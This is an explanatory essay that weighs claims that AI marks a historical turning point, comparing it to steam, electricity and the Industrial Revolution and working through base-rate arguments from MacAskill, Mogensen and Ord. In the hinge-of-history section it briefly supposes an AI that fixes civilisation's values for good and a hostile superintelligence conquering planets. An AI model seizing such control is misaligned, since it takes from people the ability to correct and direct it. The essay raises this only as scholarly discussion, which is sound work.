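# Is AI a historical turning point? How to judge the claim and its comparisons with past technologies

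## What is being claimed, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing a report, programming or reading an X-ray. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, many company heads, investors and economists have argued that current AI development is a historical turning point. They usually describe its size by comparing it to past changes. Some compare it to the Industrial Revolution, the change from hand work to machine work that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Others compare it to electricity or the atomic bomb, and the more cautious compare it to the internet or the smartphone.

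Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, claims that the turning point has already passed. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," Altman (2025) wrote on 10 June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*. An event horizon is the edge of a black hole, from which nothing returns, and "singularity" is a loose word for a time when machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The rest of the essay is milder. Altman expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant", and he thinks that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable".

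Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who heads the laboratory Google DeepMind, forecast that AI would bring change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported that August in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. When he spoke at Stanford University in 2026, he dropped the "maybe" and called the ratio "probably an underestimate", according to the transcript McDowell (2026) published on 18 June.

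The most widely read statement is an essay that Matt Shumer, co-founder of a small AI company, posted on X on 10 February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment with February 2020, weeks before the pandemic shut much of the world, and predicted "something much, much bigger than Covid". Two days later, X's counter showed 73 million views, though Hart (2026), in *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You*, does not fully trust the counter.

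Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, is the sceptic of the four, though a mild one. In *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, a Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode of 31 May 2026, the host summarises Evans's view as being that AI is as big a deal as the internet or mobile phones, "and only as big". In an undated Farnam Street interview, *Benedict Evans*, he calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone and adds that in ten years "it'll just be software". His ranking is a best guess that leaves room for AI to prove bigger. Evans (2025), in *AI Eats the World*, concedes that engineers knew the physical limits of what the next year could bring for PCs, the web and smartphones, but that nobody knows them for large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots.

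Altman, Hassabis and Shumer all sell AI, and Hassabis himself told the Stanford audience that some of the industry's messaging may have ulterior motives, such as raising money. These interests are a good reason to ask for tests, but they aren't evidence that the claims are false. Economists have made a similar claim with more hedging. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), it says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this "could" drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Some signers work in the industry, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and one organiser, Anton Korinek, is at Anthropic while on leave from his university. The statement is defensible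 as a call to prepare, but it can't be scored as a forecast because, with "could" in the wording, nothing that happens by 2036 can contradict it.

### Four claims in one

Statements like this combine up to four claims, and a listener who accepts one easily accepts the rest too.

The *claim about pace* is that AI is developing or spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The *claim about size* is that AI's total effect on the economy and society will match or exceed that of a named earlier technology. The comparison needs a name because "huge" could mean as big as the iPhone or as big as the steam engine. The *claim about lasting influence* is that people's actions in these years will shape the long-run future more than their actions at other times. The *claim about remembrance* is that future historians and the public will see these years as a turning point.

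A technology's effects can be large without being fast, or fast without being large. Steam power had large effects, but they came slowly. James Watt's improved engine went to work in 1776, yet the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, as *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts. The mobile game Pokémon Go spread quickly, with hundreds of millions of downloads in 2016, but had no notable effect on national output.

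The chess match of May 1997, in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, became famous but had little economic effect. Hassabis retold the story at Stanford, and Sequoia's *The Cognitive Revolution* retells it too. But Deep Blue combined hand-written rules of thumb with brute-force search, a method that, Hassabis pointed out, never worked even for the board game Go. Kasparov could also speak five languages and drive a car, which Deep Blue could not. The match put hardly anyone out of work, and according to Sequoia more people play chess now than ever.

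A decision can have lasting influence without becoming famous. In the 1820s the English engineer George Stephenson took the distance between his rails, about 4 feet 8 inches, from the horse-drawn colliery lines of his region. More than half of the world's railway track still has that width, to within half an inch, and few people could say who chose it or when. Those who claim that AI will have lasting influence have much larger things in mind than track width, but the example shows that contemporaries may not notice which of their decisions will last.

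In much of the public quarrel over AI, people are defending different claims. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...*, agree with Shumer that AI completes long, complex tasks at record speed but call his other conclusions irresponsible. They accept much of the claim about pace and dispute what follows from it.

In April 2025 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. It states that "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), but many readers took the title to mean that AI matters little. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, groups AI as they see it with electricity, the car and the internet. The two sceptics therefore expect AI to have a larger impact than Evans does, and not a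 much smaller one than the enthusiasts do. They disagree with the enthusiasts about how soon that impact will come and about treating AI as a separate species. A reviewer on the law site Jotwell predicted that people would misread the phrase "normal technology" and thought the misreading might even be constructive.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies to Narayanan and Kapoor by changing the question. She allows that they are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but says the right question is whether AI might do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. Both sides could be correct, because she still makes a claim about the size of AI's effect but measures it by something no statistical office records, rather than by jobs.

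### General-purpose technology, diffusion and productivity

Most of the serious argument relies on three terms from economics. A *general-purpose technology* is used in most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy lists steam, electricity and information technology, and thinks AI probably belongs with them. He adds that such a technology often brings a new method of invention, which researchers use to make other discoveries. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clear example. When DeepMind took up the problem, some fifty years of laboratory work had yielded about 150,000 protein structures. AlphaFold then predicted 200 million, and according to Hassabis three million researchers use it.

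*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a population or an economy after its invention. In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to adaptation into four steps. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then try the product. Adaptation is the last step, when people and organisations rearrange what they do around the product, and it can be slow even when invention is fast.

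In the February 2025 podcast episode *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the head of Microsoft whether that last step would hold AI back. Nadella thought it would be "a real challenge", because firms have to change their processes. A spreadsheet, for example, is of little use to a firm that still makes its forecasts by fax. Nadella recalled that before the PC, a multinational drew up its forecasts by sending faxes around, somebody turned them into an office memo, and people entered numbers after the memo was circulated.

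*Productivity* is output per hour worked or, in a broader measure called total factor productivity, output per unit of all inputs combined. A bakery that used to make 100 loaves in ten hours of work and now makes 120 has raised its output per hour by 20 percent. If it had to buy a costly oven to do so, its total factor productivity has risen by less. The effect on a whole economy also depends on how large the improved industry is. If steam doubles output per hour in an industry that makes 2 percent of everything a country produces, national output gets a one-time rise of about 2 percent. Crafts attributed steam's delay until 1830 to this effect, because the industries that first used steam were a small part of the British economy.

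Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists have since called such gaps productivity paradoxes. In December 2025, Kishtainy judged that AI had made only a modest contribution to productivity so far, and noted that people were already talking about an AI productivity paradox. He also observed that once information technology began to raise productivity, it did so faster than steam had, so AI may be faster still.

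Productivity is also a poor guide to how people experience a change, and workers at different stages of the Industrial Revolution would have judged its size very differently. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose 46 percent but real wages rose only 12 percent, according to figures Sequoia takes from the economic historian Robert Allen. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose another 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

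### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now carry out long programming jobs with little supervision. In February 2026, Shumer described telling a model in plain English what app he wanted, leaving for four hours and returning to tens of thousands of lines of finished code, which the model had tested by opening the app and clicking through it. Sequoia's investors write that the machine now does most of the programming, while the engineer directs, reviews and corrects. Systems that plan and carry out many steps with software tools are called agents, and Hassabis says they became "genuinely useful" in people's daily work in 2026. Shumer's and Hassabis's accounts both predate the models on sale in December, so they describe the minimum that AI can now do. Driverless Waymo taxis carry passengers around the San Francisco Bay Area, but robots that do general physical work are, in Shumer's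 words, "not quite there yet". Hassabis does not think anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. At Stanford he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. Later in 2026 he narrowed that to within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

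### When the period begins

"These years" have no agreed first year. A historian of the technology might choose 2012, when a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules) won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hassabis suggests 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Other candidates are 2017, when Google researchers described the transformer, the design used in today's language models, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shumer places the break later, writing that new techniques sped up progress in 2025 and that "something clicked" in early 2026. Altman would reject any choice of first year, since he sees "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on it.

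The choice of dates can make the fall in AI prices look faster or slower. In a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. His example was the price per token, the small chunk of text by which companies bill, which fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. Over sixteen months, that is a fall of more than fortyfold a year, four times his general rate. Both figures may well be right for the periods they cover.

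Recent events also influence when people date the turning point. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay and suspected that it came from disappointed users. They did not welcome this shift, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they ask how good the evidence for a view of AI's whole course could have been if one product update changed it. The same question applies to anyone persuaded by a single impressive release that a turning point has just occurred.

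The end of the period matters too. Evans likens the present to 1997 for the internet, when most of the web's effects still lay ahead. If that comparison holds, the AI period runs well into the 2030s. A period from 2012 to 2036 would also include a pandemic and several wars, and later historians might remember it for those.

### One slogan as four dated statements

Hassabis's Stanford talk is a good test case because it contains all four claims. He says AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He multiplies the two to get a hundredfold figure, which describes the impact per year, not the total impact. He also says that the next few years will be "very critical" for which way the future goes, and that in ten years people will realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity".

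As worded, none of these claims could be proved wrong. The versions below could be, but they depend on choices that Hassabis did not make and might dispute.

| Claim | Dated statement | Result that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | By spring 2028 AI makes a clear contribution to national productivity growth. | Economists who break down the growth figures up to that date still find a modest contribution or none in every large economy. |
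| Size | By 2038 output per worker in the leading AI economies is about 19 times its 2026 level. | It is lower. Below 2.8 times, AI has not even matched the Industrial Revolution. |
| Lasting influence | The main rules, ownership patterns and technical designs that governments and companies settle on for AI between 2026 and 2030 are still in force in 2060. | By 2060 their successors have replaced most of them at ordinary cost. |
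| Remembrance | In 2060 most new textbooks of world history treat the arrival of AI in the 2020s as the start of a period. | Fewer than half do. |

The deadline for the claim about pace is based on steam. Watt's engine appeared in 1776 and the first clear gains came in 1830, 54 years later. A tenth of that is just under five and a half years, which gives a deadline of spring 2028 if we count from ChatGPT, or mid-2031 if we count from early 2026. Counting from AlphaGo, Hassabis's own starting point, gives 2021, so the claim had already failed when Kishtainy surveyed the evidence in 2025. The starting date for steam can also change. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, 118 years before the gains, which would give AI until 2034, counting from ChatGPT. Depending on the dates chosen, the claim has already failed, has sixteen months left, or has almost eight years left.

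Allen's two British figures multiply to 1.46 × 1.90 = 2.77, a rise in output per worker of 177 percent over 120 years, or about 0.85 percent a year. Matching that rise in a tenth of the time, twelve years, would require growth of 8.9 percent a year. A rise ten times as large, 1,774 percent, would bring output per worker to nearly 19 times its starting level, and reaching that in twelve years would require growth of about 28 percent a year.

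Nadella proposed a test close to the lower figure. He told Patel that if this is like the Industrial Revolution, "let's have that Industrial Revolution type of growth", and set the marker at 10 percent growth in the world economy. His figure is for total output, which also grows with population, but output per worker in Britain never grew at close to that rate. He is describing growth roughly ten times as fast as in the original Industrial Revolution.

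Hassabis could object that economic output misses most of what he means by impact, above all cured diseases. At Stanford he complained about economists who ask him where AI is in the GDP figures, and he answered them by repeating the ratio. Another measure, such as life expectancy, would also work, provided that whoever prefers it says in advance which measure they will use and what level it has to reach.

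The statement about lasting influence is the least testable of the four. Proving it wrong would take a third of a century. If the arrangements of the late 2020s vanish, that counts against the claim, but if they survive, someone must still show that they mattered more than those made in other decades.

*The Unfolding of a New Era* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, reports that use of the phrases "age of AI" and "era of AI" in Google Books' digitised volumes is almost flat for 200 years and then jumps. This is evidence of how people describe their own time, but the claim about remembrance is about what people will write in 2060. They might also date a period from the 2020s because AI shares crashed and caused banks to fail, in which case the claim about remembrance would be true even though the claim about size was false.

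## Setting a starting probability

Two people can read the same news about AI and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because they start from different views of how often historical turning points occur. A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the evidence. The usual way to choose one is to take a set of similar past cases, the *reference class*, and find how often the claimed kind of event happened among them, which is the *base rate*. Evidence then raises or lowers the probability by an amount that depends on the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

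Suppose that 1 person in 100 has a certain disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 9 percent of those who don't. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 10, which is 90 divided by 9. It raises the odds of disease from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. Even though the test is good, the patient is probably healthy, because the disease is rare. We can judge claims about history the same way, by multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor.

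### The hinge of history

Philosophers have argued most about the prior for the claim about lasting influence. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that change had never been so rapid and that the next few centuries would be the most perilous in human history, though people could survive them by acting wisely. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he went further and said that this may be the most critical part of the universe's history if there is no intelligent life elsewhere in the observable universe. In his books, he asserted the idea in passing without arguing for it.

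In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) tried to make the idea precise enough to assess. He calls a time influential to the extent that a unit of resources spent directly then, rather than invested, does a lot of expected good (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability). The definition comes from the practical question of whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it for their successors. At a real return of 5 percent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptional.

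MacAskill's definition differs from the everyday sense of an important time because it depends on what people could knowingly change, whether or not they do. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do and could have kept him out of politics would count as highly influential even if they did nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered all of later history but had no way of knowing it would not. Likewise, if AI were about to settle the long-run future but nobody understood how to affect the outcome, the 2020s would not be an influential time.

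MacAskill knows of two views that would make the present the hinge. On the Time of Perils view, humanity can already destroy itself but does not yet have the wisdom, or the settlements on other planets, that would make it safe. On the Value Lock-In view, associated mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI will become far more capable than humans, and whoever controls it, or the AI itself, will be able to fix civilisation's values for good. He then tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live.

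### One in a hundred million

MacAskill's base-rate argument begins with the self-sampling assumption, under which you treat yourself, before looking at any evidence, as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If *n* people live in total, your chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*. By the same reasoning, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland.

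The next step is to estimate *n*. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and even with only a billion people per century that makes ten thousand trillion people. If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, the total would reach a trillion trillion. MacAskill also tries a much lower figure that favours the hinge claim, a hundred trillion. With *m* set at a million:

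*m*/*n* = 1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000,000

A probability of 1 in 100 million is about the chance of winning a lottery. Raising it to one in ten (odds of 1 to 9) takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to ten million. A randomised trial whose result just passes the usual test of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the two views are informal, they concern the future, and few outside critics had examined them when MacAskill wrote. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than one good trial, and reaching one in ten would require giving them about three million times as much.

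The prior is small partly because of the choice of *m*. MacAskill asks about a million individuals, but the public claim about AI concerns everybody alive in these years. If all 7.7 billion of them count, the same hundred trillion people give a prior of 1 in 13,000, and a Bayes factor of about 1,400 would raise it to one in ten. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior is less than one in a hundred trillion, even with all 7.7 billion counted.

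Evidence can outweigh even a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when someone deals one. But MacAskill also calls the hinge claim "fishy". If the cards come out in perfect order, two to ace in each suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because an unshuffled pack explains the order much better than luck does. Similarly, bad reasoning explains our impression of living at the hinge better than the impression being true. The events of our own time are more vivid to us than those of other times, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to rate the danger high. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin more than two thousand years ago that this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages" to unify China. Qin did unify China, but the moment was not as rare as Li Si claimed.

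One can measure how often contemporaries make this mistake, but MacAskill (2019) only guessed in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the blog post that grew into the article. He supposed that people had strong-looking evidence that their century was the hinge of history in just one of the last hundred centuries. Such evidence would then turn up falsely about one time in a hundred, so its Bayes factor would be at most 100. He thought one century was a conservative guess, given the founding of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation and the two world wars. A Bayes factor of 100 raises the prior he was then using for this century from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

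### Influence that grows, and two points for the other side

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on any of these priors, is that influence has increased over time and that we should expect it to keep increasing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from piles of straw. He thought slavery was natural, and he could have done nothing about an asteroid even if he had known of the danger, so we would prefer that he had saved his money for us to use. The case is less clear for 1970, but scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of creating future people became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Influence increased because knowledge and opportunities grew. Since both are likely to keep growing, our successors should be able to do more good than we can with the same resources.

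Against this, MacAskill considers how the present is plainly unusual. Humanity lives on a single planet, so one disaster could end it, its total resources are small compared with what they might become, and one person can reach nearly everyone else at once. None of this would be true of a civilisation spread over many stars. But the yearly risk of a major asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million, and a hostile superintelligence would have little more trouble conquering two planets than one. People may also remain on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, in which case this century is a small part of the single-planet period.

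Economic growth is the better argument, as MacAskill himself says. If world output grew 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output. Fast growth must therefore be a brief phase, and a society racing through possible inventions is more likely to come upon a decisive one. He reckons that someone who thinks it 10 percent likely that the most influential time falls in such a phase should think it at least 10 percent likely that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that probability gives this century 0.1 percent. MacAskill objects that growth doesn't single out this century from the next few, and that rapid change makes long-range plans harder to carry out.

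William MacAskill's article ends without a figure for his own view, which Ben Snodin thought a shame in *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*. MacAskill's 2019 post does give one in a footnote, between 0.1 and 1 percent for this century, which he called "very made-up and very unstable".

### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen objects that MacAskill has replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and fills the galaxy. If we knew that version to be true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because we would know that extinction wasn't going to happen. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, a time when survival is in doubt.

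The obvious fix is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, while allowing that the true number might be small. Mogensen shows that the base-rate argument still fails with this change. Imagine a raffle with one prize and either 10 or 1,000 tickets, with equal probability. If you hold one ticket, your chance of winning is the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, which is about 5 percent, and almost all of that comes from the possibility that there are only 10 tickets. Using the expected number of tickets, 505, would wrongly put your chance at 1 in 505, or 0.2 percent.

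For the hinge claim, let *N* be the number of people who are alive now or still to come, in millions. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is

Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

which can be vastly larger than 1/E(*N*), one divided by the expected number. Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000. The figure is thirteen orders of magnitude above the one in a million trillion that MacAskill gets for a galaxy-wide population. A Bayes factor of about 8,600 would then bring the claim to one in ten.

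The 10 percent is only an illustration. At 1 percent the contribution falls to 1 in 770,000, which is still enormous by comparison. Under Mogensen's formula, nobody can set this prior without first estimating how likely humanity is to end soon, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. The effect is even greater for a whole generation. If ours is the last, no later generation can be more influential, so a 10 percent chance of being the last gives at least a 10 percent chance of being the most influential from now on.

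MacAskill could still argue for a low starting probability by counting only people who have already lived. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the chance of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that a donor can pass money to later people but not to earlier ones, so only the comparison with later people matters to the donor's decision. MacAskill himself also believes that we are more influential than everyone before us.

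That belief is also a problem for the argument from growing influence. If we are the most influential people so far, we are already special, and by MacAskill's own rule that claim deserves a low prior. The belief also seems odd, since earlier people's actions affect everyone who comes later, including us. It makes sense only because the definition of influence excludes whatever people achieve by investing, and Mogensen can't find a clear line between investing and spending. MacAskill counts time spent winning over more altruists as investment, but it is unclear whether money spent on the same thing also counts. He also allows that people in 1600 might have had real influence by shaping the values of their age, which looks much like winning over altruists. If investment means anything done for a distant payoff, then everything done for the long-run future is investment, and there is no choice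 to make between spending and saving.

MacAskill's treatment of ignorance is also puzzling. He says we should judge expected good by *our* probabilities, but he rates people in 1600 lower because of what *they* didn't know. Their moral errors made them less likely to choose the best action, but didn't make that action any less good. Mogensen suggests asking how much good they would have done if they had tried, using their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and ours to judge how good it would have been.

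His last objection is the strongest, because it holds even if MacAskill's whole account of history is right. A donor needs to know the gap between the good done by spending and the good done by saving. If both have risen for centuries but have always been equal, the rise in the good done by spending gives no reason to wait.

### The special position of early people

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that if humanity has a vast future, the surprising fact is that we are among its first 100 billion or so members. Once we accept that, he argues, living at the most influential time adds little surprise. If a tenth of everyone who has lived so far is alive today, being in the most influential century so far is only ten times as surprising as being this early.

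There are also ordinary reasons to expect early people to matter more. Humanity can die out while it is a small population on one planet, but not all at once after it has spread across regions that can no longer reach each other. By Shlegeris's reasoning, anyone who still insists that we can't be special should doubt that we are early, perhaps because the future is short or because we live in a simulation of the past. The assumption that we can't be special also counts against saving, because the earliest savers would have extraordinary power if their money compounded for millennia.

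The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different prior in the comments under MacAskill's 2019 post. He argued that when a range has no known end, the probability should fall as one moves along it. Some events, such as extinction, can also happen only once. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard tool for such cases, the chance that an event comes in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* periods without it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord's preferred variant gives 1 in 4,002. He then measured time in human lives instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history than a two-thousandth. This raises the prior to 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on the variant.

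MacAskill objected that, by Laplace's rule, the first human would give herself an even chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a world of exactly three people, the rule gives their chances of being the most influential as 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to only 3/4 even though one of them must be. The result also depends on whether one starts counting with the first mammals, the first humans or the first factories. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later, whereas extinction or a permanent lock-in rules out another such event later. They were partly estimating different things. Ord's figure is the chance that a decisive event happens this century, and MacAskill's is the chance that we are the people best placed to affect one.

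Other commenters tested the rival priors against past events such as the Moon landing. A uniform prior would have made it almost incredible that humans would reach the Moon within the first million years of their existence. Ord's kind of prior does little better, since it would have made it surprising that they took so long. MacAskill agreed that early people deserve extra weight but disagreed about how much. Ord's 5 percent is five million times MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, so the choice of prior matters more than any evidence about AI that either of them cited.

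### What MacAskill has said since

By 2025 MacAskill had changed his view, though not because of Mogensen or Ord. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the outside view expect broad trends to continue and no particular moment to be special. Those who take the inside view start from how things work, and sometimes conclude that the broad trends must break. He had been comparing the two informally, and he judged that a certain group of inside-view thinkers had repeatedly been right about the spread of the coronavirus in early 2020, the date of the vaccine, solar power and the growth of AI.

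MacAskill's other reasons concern AI itself. Models were by then doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and investment was growing so fast that the next five to ten years would bring an unusually large share of the progress towards human-level AI. AI can go from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one only once, so he called those years "a special time".

MacAskill has changed the Bayes factor he gives to informal arguments and how much he trusts the people who make them, but not the *m*/*n* calculation. The evidence for that trust is fairly weak. He wished he had kept score more formally, and a list of successes recalled from memory is a poor substitute for a record that includes the failures. He also said that superforecasters, people with outstanding measured records of prediction, don't share many of his current views.

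*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the prospect of a century of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort supplied by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, so total effort will surge once the two are of similar size. They expect "forks in the road of human progress" over new weapons, autocracies that rely on AI, claims to resources in space, and the rights of digital beings. At ten times the speed, they note, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In 2020 MacAskill saw rapid change as limiting the influence of long-range planners, but he now treats it as the reason to prepare early. The two views are compatible if preparation is easy before the rapid change begins and nearly useless once it is under way. MacAskill has acted on the new view with papers on a global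 convention to govern an intelligence explosion and on the character of AI systems, both listed under 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*.

### Priors from counting past transformations

Earlier technologies supply a reference class for the claims about size and pace, so these claims don't require guesses about trillions of unborn people. The counts below use the 25-year period from 2012 to 2036. If events arrive at random at a steady rate of *r* per century, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − e^(−*r*/4), where e is about 2.718.

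The boldest comparison is with farming and industry. These are two transitions in the 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, or 0.001 per century. Counting only from the start of farming, about 110 centuries ago, there has been one more transition, industry, which gives a rate of 0.009 per century. Ord measures history in human lives, which makes the present century a twentieth of the total, so two transitions give a rate of 0.1 for this century. The rate varies a hundredfold depending on how history is measured, and two cases are too few to establish which measure is right.

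General-purpose technologies are more numerous, but people disagree about which technologies belong on the list. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey set six conditions in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The technology must be widely used, improve over time, prompt further inventions, lead to social and economic change, have no close substitute and start out crude. The felt-tip pen fails because it has many substitutes. The laser passes, even though it fitted into the existing economy without causing great upheaval. They admit that the boundary is a matter of degree and that arrival dates are fuzzy. The computer, for example, was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990.

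The same three economists listed 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. Over 110 centuries, that is 0.22 per century, or one every 460 years. But 14 of the 24 arrived after 1700, a rate of 4.6 per century. The list may include too many recent technologies because recent events are more vivid. For example, it places lean production, a way of running factories with little stock, alongside writing. Without lean production, biotechnology and nanotechnology, the rate since 1700 is still 3.6 per century. Bekar and colleagues report that stricter scholars accept only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, with some dispute, information technology. Three since 1700 is about one per century.

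| Claim | Basis of the count | Rate per century | Prior for 2012–2036 | Bayes factor needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: a new general-purpose technology | 14 since 1700 | 4.6 | 68% | none |
| Size: a new general-purpose technology | 3 since 1700 (strict list) | 1.0 | 22% | 3.6 |
| Size: a new general-purpose technology | 24 in 110 centuries | 0.22 | 5% | 18 |
| Size: a transition like farming or industry | 2, on the clock of human lives | 0.1 | 2.5% | 40 |
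| Size: a transition like farming or industry | 1 in 110 centuries | 0.009 | 0.23% | 440 |
| Size: a transition like farming or industry | 2 in 2,000 centuries | 0.001 | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| Lasting influence | Ord's declining prior, a quarter of his figure for the century | 0.025 to 0.05 | 0.6% to 1.3% | 80 to 160 |
| Lasting influence | 7.7 billion people out of 100 trillion | – | 0.008% | 13,000 |
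| Lasting influence | 1 million people out of 100 trillion | – | 0.000001% | 100 million |

The claim that AI will matter as much as electricity can start at a probability of about one in five and needs only modest evidence. The claim that these years will shape the long-run future more than any others starts at least 17 times lower on Ord's prior and millions of times lower on MacAskill's. The starting probability for the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is between those two, or below both if one counts by the calendar and accepts Ord's prior.

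For the claim about pace, the *m*/*n* rule counts technologies instead of people. If AI is the fourth member of the strict list and nothing else is known, it has a 1 in 4 chance of being the fastest. Compared with all 24 other technologies, it has a 1 in 25 chance, or 4 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because information technology raised productivity faster than steam did, and if later technologies tend to be faster, the newest is more likely to be the fastest.

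The size rows give the chance that *something* of that size appears in the period, and AI would be only one of the candidates. They also don't account for the thousands of people trying to build it. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a prior that includes this effort. He asked how likely artificial general intelligence would look to someone who knew only how long researchers had been trying, how much labour and computing power they had used, and that they had not yet succeeded. Laplace's rule gives any first attempt an even chance, which is far too high for a project this hard. Davidson therefore sets the chance of success on the first try separately, along with the date when serious attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and how much each failure should lower the estimate.

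His central estimates of the probability of general AI, as Holden Karnofsky reports them in *Forecasting transformative AI*, were 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. Karnofsky adds that this century looks special for many reasons even before considering the details of AI. If general AI would bring a transition as large as industrialization, the 8 percent is a better prior for the claim that AI is a turning point than the 0.23 percent from counting centuries, and a Bayes factor of about 12 would raise it to 50 percent.

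## Checking how well people have judged their own times

Many informed people say they are living through a turning point, and their testimony is the most plentiful evidence that AI is one. How strongly it supports the claim depends on how often people say this during real turning points compared with other times.

### Danto's Ideal Chronicler

The American philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that nobody can know an event's historical significance when it happens. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it down immediately. The chronicle for 23 May 1618 would record that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window. It could not include the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because the war ended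 in 1648 and nobody knew in 1618 how long it would last.

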